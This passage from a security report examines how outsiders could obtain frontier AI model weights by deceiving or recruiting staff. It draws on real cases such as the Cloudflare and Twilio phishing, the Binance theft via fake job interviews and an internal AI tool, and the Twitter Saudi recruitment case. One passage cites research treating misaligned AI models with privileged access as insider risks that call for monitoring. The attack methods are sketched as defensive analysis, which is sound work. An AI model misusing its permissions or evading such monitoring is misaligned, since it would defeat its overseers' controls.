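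The review by Prümmer and colleagues found clear gains in knowledge but not in behaviour. Its overall effect of 0.75 overstates how much training changes behaviour, because 48 of the 69 studies measured things like knowledge and intentions. In *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, the researchers speculate that each kind of behaviour may need its own form of training, which fits the success of narrow warnings.

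It is less certain how long the effects of each approach last. The phone experiment suggests that a targeted warning can lose its effect on behaviour within two weeks. The studies of annual training found no clear effect on clicking, so they could not measure how long one lasts.

A targeted warning is therefore most useful when a company knows that an attack is likely, for example after several employees report the same suspicious caller. Sending one every week would be easy, but staff might soon start to ignore the warnings, and none of these experiments tested whether they would. Fixed procedures are better for year-round protection. A company can forbid staff to lend keys or badges, and require anyone who receives an unusual request by phone to call back on a number from the company directory. Employees then don't have to judge whether a caller is honest, although such rules also fail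 if people break them to be polite.

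## Cases in which outsiders deceived company staff

The published tests provide little evidence about attackers who keep trying for months or callers who target a help desk, but real attacks provide some. The victims in the best-documented recent cases include companies with highly skilled engineers and professional security teams, where attackers still found someone to deceive. The damage depended largely on how much access a stolen password or infected computer gave the attackers.

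### One campaign against two companies

In the summer of 2022, attackers sent text messages to staff at Twilio, whose software other companies use to send texts and make calls, and at Cloudflare, which provides network and security services for websites. Employees at both companies typed their passwords into fake login pages. The attackers got into Twilio's systems but not Cloudflare's.

On 20 July 2022, attackers texted at least 76 Cloudflare employees in less than a minute, reaching some on their personal phones (Cloudflare, 2022). They also texted some employees' relatives. The texts linked to a copy of the company's login page, at an address the attackers had registered less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to detect. Three employees entered their passwords.

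The fake page sent each password to the attackers immediately and then asked for a one-time login code. At many companies, the attackers could have entered both on the real page before the code expired. But Cloudflare required every employee to sign in with a hardware key instead of a code. It recorded login attempts with correct passwords that failed because the attackers had no key.

At Twilio, the stolen credentials were enough to give the attackers access. BTW Media's *Twilio and the customer data multiplier behind one successful employee phish* gives the final count as 209 affected customers and 93 affected users of Authy, Twilio's app for generating login codes. Twilio last observed unauthorised activity on 9 August; Cloudflare dates Twilio's announcement of the breach to the day before. According to Twilio's incident report, the same attackers had probably tricked an employee over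 the phone into giving up credentials in late June, and the company had cut off their access within 12 hours. Twilio later gave hardware keys to all its employees.

The failed logins are direct evidence that the security keys mattered, because the attackers already had everything else they needed. This holds even though the two companies differed in more than their sign-in systems and Cloudflare sells several of the products it credits with protecting it.

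Three out of 76 is a failure rate of about 4%, one of the few such figures from a real attack on a technically skilled workforce. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 11%. If each person decides independently, an attacker who texts 20 people has a 56% chance of getting at least one password, even at a 4% failure rate.

Cloudflare's staff began reporting the texts almost immediately. Within about three minutes, the security team had confirmed that company devices were blocking the fake site, and within ten it had warned all employees. It finished resetting the three passwords about 45 minutes after the attack began. This response might still have been too slow without the keys.

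The company encourages staff to report anything suspicious, although more than 90% of reports turn out to be harmless. It did not reprimand the three employees.

### How phishing-resistant sign-in works

A hardware key does not depend on the employee noticing that a page is fake. The process has five steps:

1. When an employee registers the key, it creates a pair of linked numbers for the company's web address. The private number never leaves the key, and the company's server stores the public one.
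2. At each login, the server sends the employee's browser a random number that is valid only once.
3. The browser passes this number to the key, along with the address of the page that is actually open.
4. If the key holds a private number for that address, the employee touches the key to confirm, and the key produces a digital signature.
5. The server uses the public number to check the signature, and lets the employee in only if the address and the random number are both correct.

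On a fake page, the browser passes the fake address to the security key. The key has no private number for that address, so it signs nothing. Relaying the real server's random number doesn't help the attacker, because any signature from the fake page would be tied to the wrong address. Cloudflare calls this "origin binding". A six-digit code isn't tied to a website, so it works for anyone who enters it in time.

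The best data on how much this helps comes from a 2019 Google study of more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. Google's research also supports the case for hardware keys in Cloudflare's *The (hard) key to stop phishing* (2022). Google reported that each method blocked the following shares of attacks:

| Second proof of identity | Automated attacks | Mass phishing | Targeted attacks |
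|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Approval prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Hardware key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Security keys outperformed text-message codes by the widest margin in targeted attacks, which matter most for model weights. About a quarter of those attacks got past text-message codes, while Google saw no successful phishing of people who used only security keys. These people may have been more careful than average, and the study covered Google's users in general, not the staff of one company.

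Experience at companies is consistent with the study. Cloudflare has accepted only phishing-resistant second factors since February 2021, according to a later post by Cloudflare (2022). In August 2022 it reported that, like Google, it had seen no successful phishing attack since introducing the keys. This record covers only 18 months at one company and excludes any attack that nobody noticed. Even so, no training programme in the workplace trials came close to this result.

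### What hardware keys leave exposed

A security key protects the login, but an attacker may be able to take over the employee's session afterward. The server gives a logged-in browser a session token, a string of characters that saves the employee from signing in again on every page. Anyone who copies the token can often use the session without the key.

Applications use similar tokens to connect to one another. In August 2025, according to Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), attackers used stolen tokens from the sales application Salesloft Drift to reach customer data that companies such as the security firm Zscaler kept with Salesforce. Hardware keys for the victims' employees would not have stopped this, because the attackers never had to log in as an employee.

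An attacker can also trick someone into approving the wrong login on a genuine page. Microsoft, for example, lets people connect a device that has no convenient keyboard by typing a short code into a browser on another device. Verizon reports that in February 2025 attackers posed as senior government officials and abused this feature to get into Microsoft 365 accounts. The victim enters a code that the attacker has generated, which connects the attacker's device. Because the page is real, a hardware key works normally and doesn't prevent the attack. A company can prevent it by disabling the feature for staff who don't need it.

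Malicious software on an employee's computer can also get around a security key, because it can act after the employee has logged in. The fake page in the 2022 campaign was designed to download a remote-control program after collecting the login details. Nobody at Cloudflare reached that step, and the company believes its security software would have blocked the installation.

Security keys help only where a company requires them. If a system still accepts a password and a code as a fallback, an attacker will ask for those. In one set of cloud accounts that Verizon examined, 37% of organisations had an administrator account with multifactor authentication switched off.

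### Impersonating staff to the help desk

Employees lose their security keys and forget their passwords, so every company needs a way to restore their access. If a help-desk worker can register a new key after a phone call, the account is only as secure as that worker's check of the caller's identity.

In September 2023, attackers reportedly broke into the casino company MGM Resorts by posing as an employee to its IT help desk. The attack disrupted MGM's hotels and casinos, and the company told regulators it would cost about $100 million. A widely repeated story that a ten-minute call was enough is based on claims from the attackers' side, and MGM has published little about how the attackers got in.

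Marks and Spencer, a British retailer, suffered a ransomware attack in April 2025. In July, its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the intruders had got in through "sophisticated impersonation" involving a third party. The company expected the attack to reduce its profit by about £300 million. Also in April, according to Verizon, attackers took the personal data of 6.5 million members from the Co-op, another British retailer.

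Neither MGM nor Marks and Spencer has said publicly which checks the help desk made, so it is unclear whether someone broke the rules or followed rules that were too weak. Training might help with the first problem but not the second.

Verizon argues that the usual phishing exercises are poor preparation for these calls. People have time to inspect an email, but a caller can respond to each doubt as it comes up. Verizon recommends rules designed for each department's work.

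An AI company could apply its strictest rules only to the people who can reach the weights. If there are 300 of them, the company could require anyone who loses a key to appear in person, or to have a manager whom the help desk already knows confirm the request. That would be impractical for every forgotten password in a large workforce, but 300 people would rarely need it. Support workers under pressure from a plausible caller would also no longer have to decide whether to grant the request. The rule would not stop a support worker who has taken a bribe and can bypass the procedure.

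### False job candidates

An attacker posing as a job candidate deceives recruiters and managers into providing a real account and a company laptop. The company also issues the attacker a hardware key, so requiring one at login does not keep them out.

North Korea has had large numbers of workers apply for remote technical jobs under false or stolen identities, often to earn wages for the government. Some also steal data or install malicious software.

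KnowBe4, a security training company, hired an impostor in 2024. By its own account, it was recruiting a software engineer for its internal AI team and held four video interviews. The background check found nothing wrong because the applicant was using a real American's identity. Soon after the new employee's laptop arrived, it began loading malicious software. The recruiters had missed the deception, but KnowBe4's security software raised an alert, and its staff isolated the laptop within about half an hour. The company reported no loss of data.

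Amazon stopped more than 1,800 attempts by North Korean remote workers to infiltrate it, according to Verizon. Verizon attributes this to Amazon noticing an unusual delay of 110 milliseconds between keystrokes and their arrival. Such a delay can occur when an accomplice keeps the company's laptop in the United States while the worker controls it from abroad. An employer can normally measure the delay only once someone is using its equipment, so it is more useful for catching people already hired than for screening applicants. It is unknown how many workers Amazon failed to notice.

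RAND's experts judged planting a candidate to be barely feasible for anyone weaker than a leading state-backed group. The North Korean campaign is consistent with that judgment because it is a state operation, and it shows how easily a state can make repeated attempts when companies interview and employ people remotely. Anthropic has also spoken publicly about false applicants. Someone hired under false pretenses would still need to gain access to model weights, which is harder if a company gives new staff little access and increases it only as their work requires.

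### The Binance theft

An attacker can also pose as the employer. A sham job interview was one step in the theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in October 2026. The case is relevant to model weights because Binance was protecting a very valuable digital asset that only a few engineers could reach directly.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. An advertisement had placed the malicious version above the real one in search results, according to a person familiar with the case cited in *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned the engineer's role and who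 else worked on the wallets.

In September, the attackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Constantin reported in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) that the first message came through a recruitment platform from a person who claimed to direct projects at a fictitious firm. After several interviews, including one by video with someone posing as the firm's chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

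On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used one developer's computer and the other's credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. They moved 233 million XRP out of five wallets in four minutes, then took bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. Transfers continued for nearly four hours, partly because Binance had to devise new procedures to revoke the attackers' permissions. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted.

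Most of this sequence comes from Binance's own investigation, and its early findings changed. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the company first blamed one engineer's laptop, then found "additional points of breach". The attackers also used a self-destruct mechanism that erased some of their traces. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, but North Korea denies responsibility.

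Ori Segal, who runs a company that detects suspicious activity on video calls, considers the internal AI tool the only new element of the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reused credentials were all familiar methods that required no AI. The internal tool matters to AI companies because their staff use AI agents heavily. If an internal agent can read code and run commands on many systems, an intruder on one engineer's laptop may gain much of that access. A company that counts only the people who can reach its weights, and not the agents, will underestimate its exposure.

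The theft also suggests a weakness in two-person approval, which requires two authorised people to consent to a sensitive action. Attackers who control two developers' computers may be able to give both approvals themselves, unless each person has to confirm the action on a separate, secure device. It is unclear whether the script at Binance was subject to such a rule.

Segal doubts that training can teach people to recognise a sham interview, because real coding interviews also ask candidates to download and run unfamiliar code. It is safer to run such code in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be deleted afterwards, and never on a work computer. A company can also block unapproved programs on work laptops, so that its security doesn't depend on engineers remembering this precaution when they interview elsewhere.

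Employees also have a reason to hide such a mistake, since reporting it means admitting that they were looking for another job. Segal had no evidence that this delayed a report at Binance, but the incentive exists at any company. Segal suggests promising in advance that staff who report such an incident won't be punished. Cloudflare took a similar approach with its three employees, although they had much less to hide. AI researchers are in high demand and often hear from recruiters, so an approach from an unknown company would not seem strange to them.

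### Deception in breach statistics

These cases don't show how common deception is. The most widely quoted figure comes from Verizon, which analysed more than 22,000 confirmed breaches for its 2026 report and found a human element in 62% of them. The share was 60% the year before, but Verizon considers the difference too small to mean much. In Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), the share ranges from 54% in healthcare to 68% in education.

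The category covers much more than deception. DomainTools, a security company, reproduces Verizon's breakdown from the 2025 report:

| Human element, 2025 report | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| Abuse of credentials | 32% |
| Social actions, such as phishing and pretexting | 23% |
| Errors | 14% |
| Interaction with malicious software | 7% |

The shares add up to more than that year's total of 60% because one breach can fall into several categories. Credential abuse, the largest category, can begin with a password that an attacker bought or guessed as well as one that was phished. Errors include sending a file to the wrong person. Verizon has also excluded malicious insiders from the total since its 2024 report, according to the SANS Institute's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024). The total therefore can't be used to estimate the danger from recruited employees.

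Verizon's 2026 report also breaks down how breaches began, excluding errors and insider misuse. Attackers started by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of these breaches, by phishing in 16%, by abusing credentials in 13% and by pretexting in 6%. Deception, through phishing or pretexting, was the first known step in roughly a fifth of cases. Verizon began tracking pretexting separately as a first step this year because of several prominent ransomware attacks, not because its overall share had clearly risen.

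These percentages don't measure the chance that an attempt will succeed, because hardly anyone publishes the number of failed attempts. Cloudflare is an exception, and it had a commercial reason to describe an attack that its own products helped to stop. Binance says it blocked 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, but that count can't be used to calculate the attackers' success rate, because a single threat may involve many messages to many employees and the company could count only the threats it noticed.

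Undetected attacks are also missing from these records, and some crimes are easier to detect than others. Attackers who use ransomware, which was involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, must reveal the attack to collect a payment. A cryptocurrency exchange soon notices that its money is gone. But someone who copies model weights leaves the original files in place, and a spy has good reason to keep the theft secret. Verizon includes only confirmed incidents and does not claim that its data represents all breaches. Finding few weight thefts in such records would therefore be only weak evidence that few have happened.

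## Records of how insiders are recruited

Verizon's figures leave out employees who knowingly help an outsider. The best evidence about them comes from collections of past espionage and insider-crime cases. In the main American collection, more than half of the spies volunteered. Money was the most common motive, but since 1990 loyalty to another country or cause has been almost as common.

### Who the collections include

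*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 American citizens. Herbig wrote it for PERSEREC, a US defence research centre that has collected espionage cases for 30 years. Most of the people covered passed or tried to pass government secrets to a foreign state, but the total also includes leakers and people who broke export controls.

Cases from companies are closer to an AI developer's situation. CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, keeps a database of crimes by employees, contractors and business partners. From more than 700 cases, *Spotlight On* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013) selected 29 in which an insider used computers to steal trade secrets from an American organisation for a foreign beneficiary.

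Both collections miss many cases. PERSEREC acknowledged in a 2002 report, quoted by History News Network, that classified government files list more spies than the public record does. Companies can also deal with a theft privately. CERT's later statistics, in the Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), leave out cases that courts dismissed or the parties settled.

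The records show patterns among known cases but not how often employees agree when recruiters approach them, because nobody counts the employees who refuse.

The public record may exaggerate the share of insiders who volunteer. Herbig notes that the FBI reportedly watches the entrances of embassies likely to receive stolen secrets, so a volunteer who walks into one is probably easier to catch than an employee whom a professional has carefully recruited.

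### Volunteers and recruits

Carnegie Mellon University's *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (2020) divides spies into volunteers, people recruited in place, and people dispatched to take a job. North Korea's false job applicants were dispatched. Herbig's data covers the other two routes:

| Began spying | Volunteered | Recruited |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 34 | 33 |
| 1980–1989 | 47 | 27 |
| 1990–2015 | 39 | 27 |

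Of the 27 recruits since 1990, foreign intelligence services recruited 16, friends recruited eight and relatives recruited three. Among the volunteers of that period, 13 contacted a foreign embassy and at least six made their offer over the internet.

It is less clear who made the first approach in the company cases. Of the 29 that Collins and colleagues studied, the insider approached the foreign organisation in 11, and the foreign organisation approached the insider in six. The records don't show which side acted first in the other 12. The share of insiders who volunteered could therefore be anywhere from 38% to 79%.

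In CERT's wider database, outsiders recruited or induced 157 of about 1,100 malicious insiders (14%). That share is lower partly because the database includes fraud and sabotage, which an employee can easily commit alone.

A course on recognising recruiters can't do much about an employee who goes looking for a buyer.

### Motives for betrayal

Herbig assigned each person one main motive, using press reports, court papers and books:

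| Main motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Grievance, usually about work | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Wish to please someone | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |

"Divided loyalties" covers ideology as well as attachment to another country. These motives are judgements from written sources, and spies who explain themselves after an arrest have reason to choose a flattering one.

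Herbig's summary gives money as a motive for 28% of those who began since 1990. That figure understates money's importance because it is a share of all the motives recorded (37 of 134), and most people had more than one. Money was a motive for 37 of the 67 people (55%). Even so, 68% of the 67 received no payment.

Coercion is rarer than in spy fiction, but this finding may not apply to AI companies because Herbig studied only American citizens. AI companies also employ foreign nationals, and a government can threaten their relatives who still live under its control.

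Grievances seem to lead to damage more often than to theft. Only 51 of CERT's malicious insiders showed signs of being disgruntled, and 34 of those 51 sabotaged computer systems. A resentful researcher might still leak weights, since publishing them can be a form of sabotage.

CERT researchers, writing on the publisher's website InformIT, found that very few insiders who stole company secrets sold them, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Most wanted the material for a new job, a business of their own or a foreign organisation. At an AI company, an engineer leaving for a rival may therefore be more likely to steal than one who needs money, though the departing engineer may have more use for code and research notes than for the weights.

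### Consulting offers and professional contacts

Recruiters rarely need to start by asking for secrets. Herbig describes how Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman working for a Chinese contact, recruited two American officials through friendship and the promise of consulting work.

James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, was trying to start a consultancy, and Kuo became its only client. Fondren wrote 30 papers between 1997 and 2008 for $800 to $1,500 each. During that time, Fondren returned to a government job with a top secret clearance, and Kuo's contact began to demand more sensitive material. Prosecutors later described the papers as "thinly disguised regurgitations of classified military reports".

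Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, hoped to get a well-paid consulting job after he retired. Kuo offered him a partnership in a planned defence firm, paid for trips to Las Vegas and asked for unclassified documents before asking for secret ones. Bergersen believed the information was going to Taiwan, but it was going to mainland China. The FBI discovered the operation only because agents investigating another spy found Kuo's name in an address book.

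Collins and colleagues describe a similar approach to a senior research engineer at a manufacturer. An outside party invited the engineer to lecture in the engineer's country of birth, and during the visit a foreign company offered the engineer a consulting job. The company paid the engineer more than $150,000 over more than five years for trade secrets worth an estimated $45 million. The employer learned of the theft by chance, while interviewing one of the foreign company's former workers.

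Official warnings describe recruiters using the same methods online. In 2021, the British security service MI5 said that people using fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 people in the UK through professional networking sites over five years. In April 2025, American counterintelligence agencies warned current and former government employees about Chinese intelligence officers posing as consulting firms and headhunters. The success rate of such approaches can't be calculated from MI5's figure and the number of known betrayals in the case collections, because the two cover different countries and populations.

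INSA's *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025), from an American intelligence and security association, warns that foreign actors aggressively target organisations developing AI, including their contractors and foreign visa holders. A company can reduce the risk by requiring staff to declare paid outside work and invitations that include travel. The rule won't stop a determined spy, but it gives an employee in Bergersen's position a chance to get a second opinion before accepting any money.

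### The Twitter case

The best-documented case at a technology company involves two Twitter employees accused of working for Saudi Arabia. In the Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* of November 2019, an FBI agent described how they were allegedly recruited.

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. In June 2014, a Saudi official visited the San Francisco office with a group described as entrepreneurs, and Abouammo arranged the tour. The official kept in touch about verifying a royal account, a normal request to someone in Abouammo's job. In December they met in London, where the official gave him a luxury watch. Within a week, Abouammo began looking up the email address of a prominent critic of the Saudi government.

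Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a Saudi marketing company that worked for the royal family, allegedly acted as the go-between. Almutairi was in California on a student visa to learn English. In February 2015, he phoned Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer who helped keep Twitter's site running, and the two had dinner. Alzabarah sent Almutairi a CV. In May, Alzabarah flew to the Washington area for less than 12 hours at the request of the royal office where the official worked.

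A week later, Alzabarah began opening users' private data. According to the complaint, he did this for six months and viewed data from more than 6,000 accounts, about 5,500 of them on a single day. Neither employee's job required this information. A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah might have kept an old permission to use the internal tool that displayed it.

Judging by Alzabarah's private notes, money was only part of the attraction. Alzabarah wrote about a possible reward, but also about a permanent position, a secure future for the family, help with a matter concerning Alzabarah's father, and resentment that others had taken the credit. Twitter confronted Alzabarah on about 2 December 2015 and seized the company laptop. The next day, Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia with family and resigned by email from the plane.

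Only part of this story has been before a jury:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Abouammo acted as an unregistered Saudi agent | Jury convicted in 2022 |
| Abouammo received a watch worth $42,000 and two payments of $100,000 | Prosecutors presented evidence at trial |
| Abouammo received a third $100,000 after leaving Twitter | Alleged in the complaint |
| Almutairi acted as go-between | Alleged; no trial |
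| Alzabarah opened more than 6,000 accounts | Alleged; no trial |

The jury found Abouammo guilty on six of 11 counts (Axios, *Former Twitter employee convicted of spying for Saudi Arabia*, 2022) and acquitted him on five fraud counts (Department of Justice, *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent*). The guilty verdicts included conspiracy and international money laundering, because he had moved the money through a relative's bank account in Lebanon.

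The judge sentenced the former Twitter employee to 42 months in federal prison (Department of Justice, *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*). An appeals court upheld the conviction but ordered the judge to reconsider the sentence (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee's Saudi Spying Case*, 2025). In June 2026, the Supreme Court overturned one conviction, for falsifying an invoice during the investigation, because prosecutors had held the trial in the wrong state (Star-Telegram, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*). The other convictions stand.

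Alzabarah and Almutairi have not faced a jury. The Department of Justice believed both were in Saudi Arabia when it announced the charges in *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*.

Twitter could have prevented much of the alleged damage, without judging anyone's loyalty, by restricting user data earlier to staff whose duties required it, as it did in December 2015. Access controls also failed in some of the CERT cases. Collins and colleagues knew the level of access in 21 of them, and in ten the insider had no permission to view the stolen material. Some of these insiders used an existing account to reach it, while others bribed colleagues, stole their credentials or deceived them. The other 11 had permission, as a researcher working on a model's weights would. To prevent theft by people with permission, a company has to control copying as well as viewing.

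### Bribed support workers at Coinbase

Outsourced staff may be easier to bribe than a company's own engineers. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid support workers outside the United States to copy customer records. The workers could see names, addresses and images of identity documents, but not passwords or the keys that control customers' funds. The criminals wanted the records to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into sending them cryptocurrency.

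Coinbase refused to pay a $20 million ransom and estimated that the incident would cost it $180 million to $400 million. The company had already caught some of the workers through monitoring, which showed them opening records without a business reason, and had dismissed them, but the criminals still collected data on nearly 70,000 people.

This is one case, and Coinbase has not published how many workers refused a bribe. Still, the case shows that criminals can profit from bribing people with limited access. At an AI company, an outsourced help desk would be an obvious target for the same approach.

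Of the 29 company insiders studied by Collins and colleagues, 25 were full-time employees and only one was known to be a contractor. This doesn't show that contractors are safer, because the collection covers trade-secret theft, which engineers are well placed to commit, and doesn't record how many contractors the victim companies employed. An AI company has little control over an outsourcing firm's pay or hiring, but it can decide what the firm's workers can see and change.

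### What a screening test would find

When few staff are disloyal, a screening test can flag far more loyal people than disloyal ones. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of them disloyal, and uses a hypothetical test that catches 90% of disloyal people and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. This test is probably better than any that exists, yet it would flag about 250 loyal staff and only four or five disloyal ones.

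| | Disloyal | Loyal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 5 | 4,995 | 5,000 |
| Flagged by the test | 4.5 | 249.75 | 254.25 |

The test flags about 254 people, of whom four or five are disloyal, so a flagged employee has about a 98% chance of being loyal. The test still has some use, because about 1 in 56 of those flagged are disloyal, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the workforce, but it can't justify dismissing anyone.

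A second test with the same accuracy would reduce the flagged group to about 17 people, four of them disloyal, if the two tests' errors were independent. In practice, both tests might flag the same anxious people.

Testing only the people who can reach the weights reduces the number of false alarms but not the share of flags that are false. If there are 300 such people and disloyalty is equally common among them, the test would flag about 15. There is a 74% chance that none of the 300 is disloyal, in which case every flag would be wrong.

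Personal warning signs identify spies less reliably than the hypothetical test. Herbig found reports of debt trouble for 68 of the 209 spies, or 33%. If one loyal employee in ten has similar trouble, screening the same company for debt would flag one or two disloyal people and about 500 loyal ones. Only 9% of the spies had separated or divorced in the six months before they began spying, and many more loyal employees do so every year. Public sources often lack such details, so the true shares among spies may be higher.

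How a company responds to a flag matters as much as the test's accuracy. If an investigator spends one day quietly checking each flagged person's access logs, 254 flags take about a year, which is feasible for a company protecting a frontier model. If each flag leads to a suspension or a lost promotion, the company harms about 250 loyal people. If the company repeats the test every year and each year's errors are independent, about 40% of loyal staff would have had at least one false alarm after ten years.

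Monitoring what people do avoids some of these problems. Very few loyal engineers have a reason to open thousands of private accounts in a day. If a rule about unusual copying also caught 90% of disloyal staff but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of loyal staff, about half of the people it flagged would be disloyal. The company would still need a clear record of normal work, because AI researchers often move large files for legitimate reasons.

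### Vetting by nationality

Some of the case data appears to support closer checks on foreign-born staff. In 22 of the 29 cases that Collins and colleagues studied, the insider stole for an organisation or government in their country of birth. Only two of the 29 insiders were born in the United States. The researchers suggest that loyalty to a country of birth can override loyalty to an employer, and that some foreign organisations exploit that loyalty.

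But the researchers selected these cases because the beneficiary was abroad, which makes the thief more likely to be foreign-born. An engineer who stole the same secrets for an American rival would not be in the sample. PERSEREC's data has a different bias because it includes only US citizens. According to Secrecy News's account of the centre's 2008 study, 65% of American spies were native-born. Neither figure shows how likely a foreign-born employee is to steal, because that would also require a count of the foreign-born employees who did not.

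Nationality would be a poor test even if risk did differ by nationality. If 2,000 of the 5,000 staff in the earlier example were born abroad, and all five disloyal people were among them, 99.75% of the foreign-born staff would still be loyal. A policy that kept foreign-born staff away from sensitive work would exclude 1,995 loyal people to stop five, and a foreign intelligence service could respond by recruiting someone born locally.

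Screening staff by national origin could seriously harm AI companies, which recruit researchers from all over the world. Some researchers would leave or never apply, and a rival company or country might hire them. American law also generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. The US Justice Department faced a similar objection to its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that began in 2018. It ended the programme in 2022 after complaints that it cast suspicion on scientists with Chinese ties. The official who ended it had seen no sign of bias in the department's decisions but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

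Supporters of stricter vetting are right that some governments put pressure on citizens abroad and their families, and a company that ignores this leaves those employees to face it alone. The better response is to check everyone with access to the weights in the same way, whatever their nationality, and to offer confidential help to anyone who comes under pressure. The checks can cover foreign payments, outside work and threats to relatives.

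### Monitoring staff and supporting them

The US government checks people with access to secrets more closely than most companies do. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, list its main measures: common standards for granting access, continuous vetting, early contact with people who seem to be heading towards a harmful act, and monitoring of activity on classified networks. They want similar controls for AI models with privileged access, since models can also misuse their permissions. They do not measure how well the controls work on people.

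Continuous checks have a clear advantage over a check at hiring because many of the known problems developed later. Herbig describes a common sequence in which a personal difficulty grows over months until an event such as a lawyer's bill makes espionage seem like a way out. Most of the insiders in the CERT collection stole shortly before they resigned or changed jobs. A company can therefore learn more by reviewing recent copying when someone resigns than by repeating its job interview questions.

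Extensive monitoring can also damage the trust that security depends on. Researchers who think their employer reads their private messages may move conversations elsewhere. Herbig notes that people already resist reporting worrying behaviour by those around them. They will probably be even less willing if a report could end a friend's career.

A 2006 comparison of spies and saboteurs, which Herbig summarises, found that stressful events, including punishment by the employer, made an attack more likely in most cases. Worrying behaviour was often visible beforehand, and many organisations missed or ignored broken rules. These findings are the main argument for programmes that begin by supporting staff in trouble. An early offer of debt advice, counselling or a change of manager might relieve the pressure before it leads to a crime. It would also help the loyal majority, so a false alarm would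 do little harm.

The argument is plausible, but the case collections can't test it because they don't include employees who got help and stayed loyal. Support also does little to stop someone who steals out of conviction or for a better job, and it will fail if staff believe they will lose their access by asking for help. A company could keep the support service separate from the security team and promise to pass on information only if there is a specific threat. It would still need technical limits on copying and two-person approval for the most sensitive actions, because some disloyal employees will show no sign of trouble.

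## Incidents and disclosures at AI companies

The espionage and insider-crime collections cover years when AI companies had little worth stealing. Direct evidence about these companies comes from a few court cases, news reports and company statements, nearly all since 2023. In the main public cases, no outsider stole weights by tricking or recruiting a frontier developer's employee, but the weights of two well-known models leaked after their developers had given copies to people outside the company.

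In this table, "proved" means that a jury convicted someone.

| Incident | Standing | Were weights involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Google engineer copied AI trade secrets, 2022–23 | Proved | No |
| OpenAI engineer allegedly hid a recorder, 2026 | Charged; no trial yet | OpenAI said in October it had no sign of this |
| xAI engineer allegedly copied secrets before leaving, 2025 | Alleged in a civil suit | Not specified |
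| Customer's employee leaked a Mistral model, 2024 | Stated by the company | Yes |
| Hacker read OpenAI's internal messages, 2023 | Reported from unnamed sources | No, according to the report |
| Phishing emails to OpenAI staff, 2024 | Stated by the company | No |
| Staff warned of wide internal access at OpenAI | Reported from unnamed sources | OpenAI says its main code store holds no weights |
| Applicants with false identities at Anthropic | Stated by the company | No theft disclosed |
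| Outsiders used an Anthropic model through a vendor, 2026 | Reported from unnamed sources; Anthropic said it was investigating | They used the model but did not copy it |

### Weights that leaked from outside the developer

In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Within days, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an older model, watermarked so that Mistral could recognise it.

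The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, about a week after Meta announced the model. Meta was sending the weights to researchers who applied for them, and someone posted the files for anyone to download.

Neither leak required deceiving the developer's own staff, so training them would have made no difference. A watermark can help identify a leaked copy but can't retrieve it. These cases show the risk of letting other organisations run a model on their own premises, where the developer depends on employees it did not hire and can't monitor. They are less informative about the risk to a company that keeps its best model on its own servers.

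### Engineers who took secrets to another employer

The strongest evidence of insider theft at a frontier AI company is the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account. The pages described Google's AI chips and the systems that link thousands of them to train models, but did not include model weights. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage (stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government) and seven counts of trade-secret theft.

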